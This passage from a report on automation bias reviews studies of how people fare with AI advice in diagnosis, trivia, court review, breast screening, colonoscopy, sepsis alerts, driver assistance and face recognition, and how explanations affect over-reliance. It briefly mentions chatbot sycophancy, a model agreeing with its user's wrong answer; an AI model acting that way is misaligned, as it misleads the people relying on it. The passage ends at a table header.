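In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) used a design closer to the one with the eardrum photographs and inserted errors into a language model's advice. The participants were doctors registered in Pakistan who had completed training in what language models can do, how to instruct them and how to evaluate their output. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, while a registry entry, *automation bias in physician llm diagnostic reasoning*, lists 44. A registration with the same title as the protocol lists the model as ChatGPT-4o.

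The doctors diagnosed six cases and could consult, change or ignore the model's suggestions. One group received suggestions without errors, and the other received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, the first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%. The newsletter describes the gap as 14 percentage points, although these averages differ by 11.6. The larger figure may come from a statistical adjustment.

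If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, wrong advice lowered scores on the other three by about 23 points compared with right advice. Like the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the trial did not measure accuracy without AI. It therefore shows that trained doctors miss some of a model's errors, but not that they would have done better alone. It also cannot show how much the training helped, because all the doctors had received it.

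The same research group has since run a trial with ChatGPT-5.1 and 72 physicians. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes it as a test of whether a behavioral nudge can reduce automation bias.

### Two suggestions from GPT-5-mini

People should be most useful on questions where a model's confidence is lowest. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini answer each of their questions 20 times and report its confidence, and they recruited more than 420 members of the public to answer the same questions. GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, excluding one set of questions that were very easy for the model. The majority answer from the human participants was right 49.9% of the time.

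The researchers then picked out the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. On 122 of these questions, people alone were right 28.4% of the time, the model 37.7%, and people who saw the two suggestions 38.3%. People who saw the suggestions did clearly better than people alone, but their lead over the model amounted to less than one question.

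The suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model's own answer was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, an increase that could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues conclude that seeing a model's answers leads people to over-rely on it. Earlier rater-assistance experiments at Google DeepMind had suggested that just showing people a model's output often helps little.

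Even on the questions the model got wrong, people with its suggestions did at least as well as people without them, perhaps because the second suggestion was sometimes right. About a third of the overall improvement came from these questions, since they made up most of the set. The larger of the two effects is equivalent to only about 8 questions out of 46, and the smaller to about 4 out of 76. People working alone got fewer than three in ten of the questions right, so bad advice had few correct answers to overturn.

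However, people tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. On tedious questions, such as those about a long text, some accepted a suggestion without checking it to save effort.

Xu and colleagues also tried breaking each question into smaller parts. People answered the parts on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence, and the model then assembled a final answer. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but fell by 41.7 points on a set of no more than about 15 advanced science questions. The fall is the kind of loss this report covers, although the model, not the person, gave the final answer. The method produced no gain on tests of deception. The model had split the conversations by topic, such as gardening advice, and included no question about whether the AI in them was behaving suspiciously.

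### Confidence when the person and the AI disagree

A confidence score could show people when to overrule a model if it is lower when the model is wrong. GPT-5-mini's confidence was not much lower on wrong answers than on right ones, and it had a similar spread on both. On the deception tests, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Xu and colleagues used confidence to decide which questions to leave to people and which to the model. The best version was right on 69.3% of questions, 0.4 percentage points better than the model alone, but the study was far too small to detect a difference of that size.

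Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem in *AI, Take the Wheel*, a study of 23 experienced trivia players in two tournaments. The players worked with 16 AI agents that other people had built for the competition using models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. For each question in the collaborative rounds, a team of players agreed on a first guess, saw answers from two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. Each AI answer came with a confidence score and an explanation.

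One question asked for the element halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, which is nitrogen. One agent reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic error and answered carbon with 93% confidence. Another answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. The players had already guessed nitrogen and kept that answer, but following the higher confidence score would have led them to carbon. Across the tournaments, when the players and an AI disagreed, the AI's reported confidence predicted who was right barely better than chance. Part of the reason may be that the scores came from different agents, and 90% from one need not mean the same as 90% from another.

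The teams' final answers were nevertheless right 81.4% of the time, compared with 42.6% for their first guesses and 59.2% for a randomly chosen AI teammate. Always choosing the better of the two AI answers would have scored only 77.5%. Teams kept a correct first guess 98% of the time.

Some of this success comes from the design. The question writers aimed for questions on which the players and the AI could make up for each other's weaknesses. Players may not have tried as hard on their first guesses, which earned no points, and they had more time to discuss before their final answer. There was no separate control group playing without AI, so if effort or discussion time affected the scores, the rise from 42.6% to 81.4% overstates what the AI's answers added.

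Trivia players also tend to know when they don't know something. In about half of the cases, a team had no first guess or was unsure of it, and in those cases it took an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. Having no guess is a clear signal to accept help, but the imaginary nurse with a "low risk" label gets no such signal because the patient looks stable.

When an AI teammate confirmed the players' wrong first guess, the team failed to switch to the right answer 60.7% of the time, compared with 3.7% overall. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. A chatbot's tendency to agree with its user, called *sycophancy*, could do similar harm without a second agent, which is one reason researchers have tested warnings about it.

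Players favoured explanations that contained quotations or closely matched the wording of the question, but these features did not reliably accompany right answers. Coherent reasoning and a clear understanding of the question, as judged by another language model, were better signs of a right answer. Citing specific evidence from the question was the only kind of feature among the best predictors of both a right answer and the players' choice.

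### Checking court cases with citations

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built around evidence that a person can check. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. In Los Angeles, court lawyers have about four minutes to check each request from a company that buys and collects debts. The researchers examined 188 cases in which the court had granted such a request and found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

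Their assistant, built on GPT-4.1, searches the case files and indicates whether a case meets each of seven legal requirements. It quotes the passage or table behind each recommendation and highlights it in the original document. The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to review 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. The students had up to ten minutes per case.

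Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster than students alone. Averaged over the seven requirements, students alone were right about 88% of the time, the assistant alone 93%, and students with the assistant 94%. Students with the assistant did better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but only by one to three points, which could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the assistant helped students (augmentation), but it is only weak evidence that students with the assistant do better than the assistant alone (synergy).

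The students accepted some wrong recommendations on matters that unassisted students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. When the amount requested didn't match the original complaint, they rejected 17 of 18 requests, while students who worked alone rejected 11.

Checking was relatively easy in this task. If the assistant gives the date of a debtor's last payment, a student can look at the highlighted line and see whether the date is there. Without the assistant, finding that line might mean reading 55 pages. The largest improvements were on requirements that involved searching long documents. The consultants had no similarly easy way to check GPT-4's choice of brand, because to recognise the error they had to combine the information in the spreadsheet and the interviews themselves.

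A correct quotation can still mislead if the decisive evidence is elsewhere in the file. All the test cases also came from the same court and the same type of lawsuit as the 20 cases the researchers used to develop the assistant. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well students would catch its errors in other types of lawsuit, such as evictions, or in documents from another state.

### A diagnostic assistant in simulated consultations

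Physicians benefited from a language model under less favourable conditions in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026). Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, based on 40 deliberately difficult cases. In 140 randomly selected consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, doctors worked alone and without reference materials.

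The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. At least one was correct in 65% of consultations without the assistant and 75% with it. After adjustment for differences between doctors and between cases, the figures were 62.3% and 74.6%. When only the first diagnosis was counted, accuracy rose from 50.8% to 56.4%, but that difference could be due to chance. The assistant may have helped doctors more to list the correct diagnosis than to rank it first.

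The doctors do not seem to have distinguished well between right and wrong suggestions. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, their first diagnosis matched it in 56.9% of consultations if they could see it and 40.4% if they could not. When it was right, the figures were about 82% and 64%. Seeing the suggestion raised agreement by about 17 points in either case, and doctors did better overall because the suggestion was right more often than wrong. The rise in agreement with wrong suggestions was not statistically significant. It also doesn't measure lost accuracy, because some of those doctors would have given a different wrong diagnosis without the assistant.

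On the easiest quarter of cases, the doctors were 7.7 points less accurate with the assistant, while on the hardest quarter they were 43.9 points more accurate. This would fit the switching formula, because doctors have more correct answers to lose on easy cases. But Cusacovich and colleagues defined an easy case as one that doctors without the assistant had diagnosed correctly. Some of those doctors will have been lucky, so a second group would probably do worse on the same cases even if the assistant had no effect. The same problem exaggerates the gain on hard cases. The researchers treat these results as a source of hypotheses.

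The overall gain may also be larger than it would be in a clinic, where doctors normally have reference materials. In an earlier randomised study that Cusacovich and colleagues cite, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources, even though the model did well alone. The simulated patients also ran on a version of GPT-4o, so the assistant was interpreting speech generated by a model closely related to its own. One of the paper's listed affiliations is Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

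### Fewer errors and errors that are easier to notice

Most of these experiments used GPT-4, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. Some used the newer GPT-5-mini and ChatGPT-5.1, but OpenAI has since released more capable models. Agarwal and colleagues' estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that people may add almost nothing to simple fact-checking. That doesn't mean people will be better at noticing the mistakes that remain.

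In the switching formula, a more capable model lowers the share of cases where the AI is wrong and the person is right, while errors that are easier to notice lower the rate at which people accept them. Suppose that in 10% of cases, an older model is wrong and its user is right, and the user accepts 30% of those errors. The user loses 3 percentage points of accuracy. If a newer model makes half as many such errors but explains them so well that the user accepts 60%, the loss is still 3 points. The newer model may leave its user better off overall, because it also corrects more of the user's mistakes, but the errors the user accepts would be harder to find afterwards.

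GPT-4 made the consultants' wrong answers read better, which makes the errors harder for the next reader to notice. The court assistant's citations were meant to make wrong recommendations easier to spot, without requiring the model to be right more often. But Worledge and colleagues did not test the assistant without citations, so their experiment cannot show how many of the caught errors would have been missed without them.

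A stronger model also leaves less room for harm in ordinary use. GPT-5-mini was wrong and most people were right on only 8.9% of the questions Xu and colleagues used to test their methods. People who always followed the model would have lost at most those answers and gained far more on the other questions. That share could be much larger for specialists working in their own field, as it was for the consultants with the brand case. Xu and colleagues caution that their results might be very different with experts.

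People who use a model that is nearly always right, and who seldom find out when it was wrong, also have far fewer chances to learn where it fails. The trivia players became much better at choosing between two AI teammates that disagreed, picking the right one 27.1% of the time early on and 87.5% later, but their teammates were weak and often disagreed, and the players saw the answer after every question.

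## What records and accident investigations of systems in use show

Experimenters can have comparable people decide the same cases with and without an AI. Hospitals, carmakers and police forces seldom do this. A hospital's records show what clinicians decided with a tool, but not what they would have decided about the same patients without it. Accident reports can explain how someone came to rely on a failing system, but they leave out the times when the same system helped, so they can't show whether its users do worse overall.

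### Breast screening

Breast screening has some of the best records, because screening programmes later learn about many of the cancers they missed. Radiologists have also spent decades using computer-aided detection software, which marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. US regulators approved it in 1998, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

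Early results were encouraging. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes a study by Freer and Ulissey in which radiologists found 19.5% more cancers after they began using the software, while the share of women they called back for more tests rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. Radiologists had to read each mammogram on their own before looking at the software's marks. Most marks were false, and the radiologists in that study rejected 97.4% of them.

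Larger studies of ordinary practice were less favourable. Fenton and colleagues (2007) examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 US sites, seven of which adopted the software during the study. At those seven, specificity (the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared) fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after adoption, according to NEJM Clinician. That is 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. Biopsies rose by 19.7% and the cancer detection rate did not change, according to Contemporary OB/GYN. Radiologists were therefore less accurate overall with the software, though some may still have been getting used to it.

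*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with computer-aided detection software and 129,807 that they read without it. The study covered 271 radiologists at 66 facilities, and the software did not improve any measure of accuracy, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015). Radiologists who used the software found more ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue, but not more invasive cancers, according to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography*.

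Some of these radiologists read mammograms both with and without the software, so Lehman and colleagues could compare each radiologist's results under the two conditions. The radiologists' odds of detecting a cancer with the software were 0.53 times their odds without it (95% interval 0.29 to 0.97). At that ratio, a radiologist who would find 87% of cancers alone would find about 78% with the software. This is unusually direct evidence from routine work that people did worse with a computer's help, but it isn't conclusive, because the estimate is imprecise and the two sets of mammograms came from different women. One possible reason for the loss is that the software did not mark every suspicious area, and some radiologists may have looked less carefully where there were no marks.

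A large randomised trial of newer software had a much better result. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The table adds detection rates and workload from an earlier analysis of the trial, which Sánchez summarises.

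| | Two radiologists, no AI | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Sensitivity | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | Standard | 44% lower |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Their rate was 12% lower with AI support, but chance could explain the difference. The trial was designed to show that AI support did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the data ruled out an increase above 18%. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers and interval cancers combined. About two thirds of its improvement came from the extra cancers found at screening, some of which might never have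 harmed the woman. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The MASAI software works differently from the older software. It is a convolutional neural network, a model that learns from example images which patterns to look for, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The older software only added marks to a mammogram, while the MASAI software also helped determine how many radiologists would read it. It scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The radiologists also saw marks on suspicious areas, according to Lund University, which took part in the trial.

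This division of work assigns the second radiologist to the mammograms most likely to show cancer. In a set of Norwegian mammograms, the version of the software that MASAI used gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, but to only 45.0% of interval cancers. When a cancer gets a lower score, only one radiologist reads the mammogram, and the absence of marks may reassure that radiologist, as it seemed to reassure readers in the experiments with planted or selected errors. MASAI shows that the gains outweighed any such losses in this population, but it can't show whether the marks made individual radiologists more accurate, because the number of readers changed at the same time.

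Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did not show the AI's results to the two radiologists who first read each examination, so they could not over-rely on them. The AI acted as a third reader, and radiologists met to discuss any examination it scored above a set threshold, even if neither of the first two readers had found anything.

### Colonoscopy and loss of skill

A person's unaided accuracy can also change after they start working with an AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced an AI for finding polyps in late 2021. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres then used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers measured how often an examination found at least one adenoma in the three months before the AI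 was introduced and the three months after.

| | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who regularly use AI become less focused and motivated when they work without it.

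Whether the AI helped in these centres depends on what its results are compared with. Endoscopists found adenomas in 2.9 percentage points more examinations with the AI on than with it off in the same months. But their detection rate with the AI on was 3.1 points lower than it had been before the AI arrived. Either difference could be due to chance. If the loss of skill is real, a trial that compares AI-on days with AI-off days could show a benefit from AI even though patients were better off before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues think this may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in earlier randomised trials. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that one would first have to check whether the endoscopists in each trial's control group had used AI before.

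The fall in Poland may have had other causes. The country suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the heavier workload could itself have lowered detection. He also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience would lose skill in three months, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*.

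The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, but the reason for the examination was missing from more than a third of the records. The records also left out how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which Zhou considers an important omission. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if those initial rates had been unusually high by chance. Endoscopists found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and these matter most for preventing cancer.

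A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI. They counted the examinations in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
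|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced endoscopists' gain with the AI was statistically significant. After the AI was removed, the odds of finding a polyp were 1.03 times their original level for inexperienced endoscopists (95% interval 0.79 to 1.34) and 0.93 times for experienced ones (0.76 to 1.12). In Poland, the corresponding figure for adenomas was 0.69, below both intervals. But the inexperienced endoscopists also gained more than a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

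The two studies also measured different things. The Polish endoscopists were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the loss in Poland may have been temporary. In a reply to letters about their study, the Polish researchers called the work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

### A sepsis alert during the pandemic

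The University of Michigan's hospital used a model from Epic Systems to alert staff to possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, but switched the alerts off in April 2020. Finlayson and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that COVID-19 had changed the hospital's mix of patients and the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever that would once have suggested sepsis now often came from the virus. This is the same kind of distribution shift as on the invented ward where many patients take beta-blockers.

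The hospital noticed this shift because the model produced many false alarms, each of which reached someone who could examine the patient, and because everyone knew that a pandemic had begun. The hospital also had a clinical AI committee that could turn the model off. Wong and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts at 24 US hospitals around the start of the pandemic and found that they rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, so alerts per patient more than doubled. A hospital could have detected this by counting alerts and patients, without knowing which patients had sepsis.

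When the model misses a patient, nurses see no alert and have no reason to suspect an error. Another study by Wong and colleagues (2021) reviewed about 38,000 stays at the same Michigan hospital from before the pandemic and found that the model had failed to flag 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Epic says that its model improved outcomes in studies in clinical settings and that a second version performs better, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*.

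Clinicians can find it hard to reject an alert even when they recognise that it is wrong. Scientific American describes how a sepsis alert at a Nevada hospital led a charge nurse to order intravenous fluids for an elderly woman with low blood pressure. Another nurse, Adam Hart, saw that she had a dialysis catheter and warned that her kidneys could not cope with the fluid. This was a good reason to overrule the AI, but hospital protocol made the AI's suggestion an order, and the charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert. Hart refused, and a doctor who overheard them chose a different treatment.

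### Driver assistance outside its design conditions

Manufacturers design driver-assistance systems for particular conditions, such as certain kinds of road, speed or weather, which engineers call the *operational design domain*. Driving outside this domain differs somewhat from meeting an out-of-distribution case, because the manufacturer lists the domain's conditions in writing. A driver can check a road against that list more easily than a nurse can compare a patient with thousands of training records.

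In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on a Florida highway drove into the side of a truck crossing its path, killing the Tesla's driver. The car's Autopilot system was steering and controlling the speed. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation of the crash as *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems and a Tractor-Semitrailer Truck Near Williston, Florida* (2017). Tesla had designed Autopilot's steering for highways that vehicles enter and leave only by ramps, but this highway had ordinary crossings. The driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of those 37 minutes.

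The driver could have known that he was outside the design conditions. The owner's manual described the roads the system was designed for, and he could see the crossings. The truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds, according to a separate federal investigation. But he could still turn Autopilot on there, and long stretches without trouble gave him little reason to doubt it. The dashboard gave no warning that the system might not detect a truck crossing ahead. The Board blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and the Tesla driver for over-relying on the automation. It also faulted the system's design for allowing him to disengage from driving for so long.

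The Board recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers build in safeguards that limit such systems to the conditions they are meant for. It also asked the federal road safety regulator to find a way to verify that carmakers had done so. In March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 hit a crossing truck on another Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. He had turned on Autopilot about ten seconds before the crash. The Board named Tesla's failure to restrict the system as a contributing cause. Tesla had told the Board that such limits do not apply to driver assistance because the driver decides where using it is acceptable.

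Under that argument, the driver must recognise unsuitable conditions. On these roads that was easy in principle, since a crossing is visible and a car with a map can often identify the type of road. Restricting Autopilot by location would have prevented its use in both crashes without relying on the driver, but it would not help with an unusual object on a permitted road.

Neither report shows whether people drive less safely with Autopilot than without it. The federal regulator tried to answer part of that question in 2017 and reported that crash rates fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed the steering feature in its cars. In 2019, Quality Control Systems, a research company that had obtained the data, found that mileage figures were missing for most of the cars. Among the 5,714 cars with complete figures, the crash rate had risen by 59%. Both analyses compared cars before and after the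 feature became available, not journeys with the feature on and off, so neither gives a crash rate for people driving without assistance.

### A face-recognition match from a poor image

In October 2018, a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. A security camera recorded him in dim light, wearing a cap and not looking at the lens. Michigan's state police searched a photo database for similar faces, and the results included Robert Williams's old driving-licence photo. Detroit police arrested Williams in front of his family in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. He had not committed the theft, as Kashmir Hill reported in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020) in the New York Times.

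A face-recognition system compares measurements of one face with those of many others and ranks the closest. It can produce a ranking even when the right person is not in the database or the image contains too little information to identify anyone. The state police report did carry a general warning, in capital letters, that the result was only an investigative lead and not grounds for arrest.

The detectives looked for confirmation but did not get independent evidence. They showed six photographs, including Williams's, to a security contractor who had watched the camera footage but had never seen the thief in person. She chose Williams. The software had already selected him because he resembled the man in the footage, so her choice mostly repeated the same evidence. Detectives who treated it as a second source were counting much of that evidence twice. They could have checked where Williams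 was on the day of the theft before they arrested him.

The case clearly shows that a wrong match can lead to a wrongful arrest, but not how often this happens or how it compares with ordinary police work, in which witnesses also misidentify people. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit's police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a face-recognition match alone, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one. They also agreed to review earlier cases in which they used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant.

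### What monitoring would have to record

To find out whether people with AI do worse than people alone, an organisation needs some decisions that people made without the AI. It can record each person's answer before showing them the AI's, or turn the AI off for randomly chosen cases or days, as the Polish centres did. It should also keep records from before the AI arrived, so that it can detect any later decline in unaided skill. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice without it.

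For every case, the organisation would have to record the AI's recommendation, the person's final decision and, once it is known, the correct answer. It would have to look for that answer even when neither the person nor the AI raised a concern, as breast-screening programmes do when they count interval cancers. If a hospital reviews only its sepsis alerts, it will not learn about the patients its model missed. Similarly, a police force cannot tell from its arrests alone how many searches did not lead to an arrest.

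Testing a system alongside existing methods can show early whether it helps. UC Davis Health, a hospital system in California, tried a wearable sensor called BioButton that alerted nurses to changes in patients' vital signs. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, said nurses detected the sickest patients' problems much faster than the device did. The hospital told Scientific American that it kept its existing monitors running during the trial and decided against the device because the alerts offered no clear advantage.

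The records must also include the type of case, such as the ward, the scanner or the kind of road. In the worked example where one case in ten is unfamiliar, the team is right on 83% of all cases and people alone on 80%, so an organisation that looked only at the average would conclude that the AI was helping. On the unfamiliar cases, the team is right on 56%. To detect a loss that large, each group would usually need about 55 unfamiliar cases, or about 550 cases of all kinds, provided that someone had recorded which ones were unfamiliar. To detect a smaller loss, from 80% to 75%, each group would need about 1,100 unfamiliar cases, or about 11,000 of all kinds. A single ward could need years to collect that many, and by then the hospital's patients, staff or AI might have changed.

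## Experiments with explanations and with deciding before seeing the advice

If nurses do worse with an AI on some patients, a hospital could change what the AI shows the nurses. Designers have most often tried adding explanations, hoping that people who see the reason for a recommendation will notice when it is bad and reject the recommendation. For example, a nurse who saw that a dashboard had rated a patient "low risk" because of last week's blood test would have reason to reconsider the rating.

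Some explanations highlight the features that most influenced the recommendation, such as words in a review or a patient's pulse. Others show similar examples from the training data, give a written rationale, or quote evidence from documents, as the court assistant did. Explanations made no significant difference on average in the 2024 meta-analysis. Experiments that look at right and wrong recommendations separately help explain why.

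### Highlighted words and written reasons

In most early studies of explanations, the AI was much more accurate than its users, so anything that made people follow it more would have raised their accuracy. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by choosing cases where people and the AI were about equally accurate. In two tasks, participants judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative. In a third, they answered 20 logic questions from a preparation book for the US law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

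Each condition had about 100 participants. One group worked alone, one saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw explanations. For the reviews, the explanations highlighted the words that counted most towards the AI's answer, or towards both possible answers. For the logic questions, they gave reasons in one or two sentences, which a researcher either wrote or adapted from the book. Adaptive explanations covered only the AI's answer when its confidence was high, and also covered the second most likely answer when its confidence was low.

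On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding highlights for the AI's answer gave 88%, not a significant change. In all three tasks, every group with the AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone. But no type of explanation, including highlights a researcher had chosen by hand, did significantly better than showing only the AI's answer and confidence.

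On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the explanations raised accuracy by 5% even when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those errors without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious mistakes led them to rely on the AI less.

The two effects roughly cancelled out because the AI was usually right. With 42 right answers and 8 wrong ones, a gain of 1 percentage point on the right answers offsets a loss of about 5 points on the wrong ones. If a distribution shift made the AI wrong half the time and people responded to its explanations in the same way, the explanations would lower accuracy by about 2 points.

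In this experiment, the AI's confidence was also an unusually good guide to whether it was right. Seven of its eight errors on each set of reviews were in the half where it was less confident. The reviews came from the same collections as the training data, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would add anything when an AI is confident and wrong about an unfamiliar case.

Few participants seem to have used the explanations as the designers hoped. In written comments, 138 said they had used them, but only 17 mentioned checking the AI's reasoning and 29 said the explanations helped them read faster. People also liked explanations that did not help them. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the adaptive version with hand-picked highlights found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence.

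### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person check the AI's answer. Suppose an AI claims that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI draws the route, the person can quickly check whether it crosses a wall.

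An explanation like this can make even a very inaccurate AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right 80% of the time, with help from an AI that is right 10% of the time. If the explanations always reveal whether the AI is right, the person can accept its answer on that 10% of images and work out the other 90% alone, which raises their accuracy to 82%.

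Highlighted words seldom make an AI's answer easy to check. In one example, a film review begins by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. If an AI labels the review "positive" and highlights the praise, someone who reads only the highlighted words will agree with the label. A highlighted sentence can settle a question such as where Albert Einstein was born, if it comes from a trusted source and names the city. A bad explanation can also lead someone to reject a right answer and make a mistake.

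Fok and Weld compared their theory with earlier studies covering 29 tasks. They judged that the explanations made answers checkable in five tasks, and all five showed synergy. Of the other 24 tasks, 21 showed no synergy, and in the remaining three the AI's answer and confidence were enough to produce it without an explanation. This fits the theory, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations counted as checkable. One result is also doubtful, because they count a trivia experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber as synergy, while an earlier paper by Bansal and colleagues, which Fok and Weld co-wrote, lists it among studies where the AI would have done better alone.

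*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea more directly by varying how hard it was to check an answer. In five studies, 731 people decided which of four exits a maze led to, usually with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

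The highlighted route reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes, which were grids of 50 by 50 squares, and accuracy rose too. It did not reduce over-reliance on small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, or on medium-sized ones, where the researchers had expected a reduction. Written directions such as "left, up, right" took more effort to check and were no better than having no explanation.

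Over-reliance disappeared when the route turned blue after crossing a wall, which made the mistake obvious. But only 15 people saw this version, and each judged just three mazes on which the AI was wrong. In another of the studies, over-reliance fell when participants earned 50 cents for each correct maze instead of 1 cent. These results agree with the model by Holstein and colleagues, in which people accept worse advice when checking takes more effort or being right pays less.

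The maze studies show that explanations can reduce over-reliance. They don't show that people did better with the AI than they would have alone, because the main comparisons were between groups that all had the AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues also put a visible error in every wrong explanation, and they acknowledge that real explanations are less ideal. For example, if a dashboard rates a patient "low risk" because of a steady pulse, the nurse can check the pulse but can't check whether a steady pulse means the patient is safe.

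### Evidence without a verdict

A designer can also show people the evidence an AI found without its conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind. Participants judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were factually accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and gave a verdict with a confidence score.

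The assistant was right on 87.7% of all the sentences and people alone on 75.1%, so the researchers focused on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident. On these, the assistant was right about 60% of the time and people alone about 69%. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of the assistant's output. The table splits the main results by whether the assistant's verdict was right, including for groups that did not see the verdict.

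| What participants saw | Accuracy when the verdict was right | Accuracy when the verdict was wrong |
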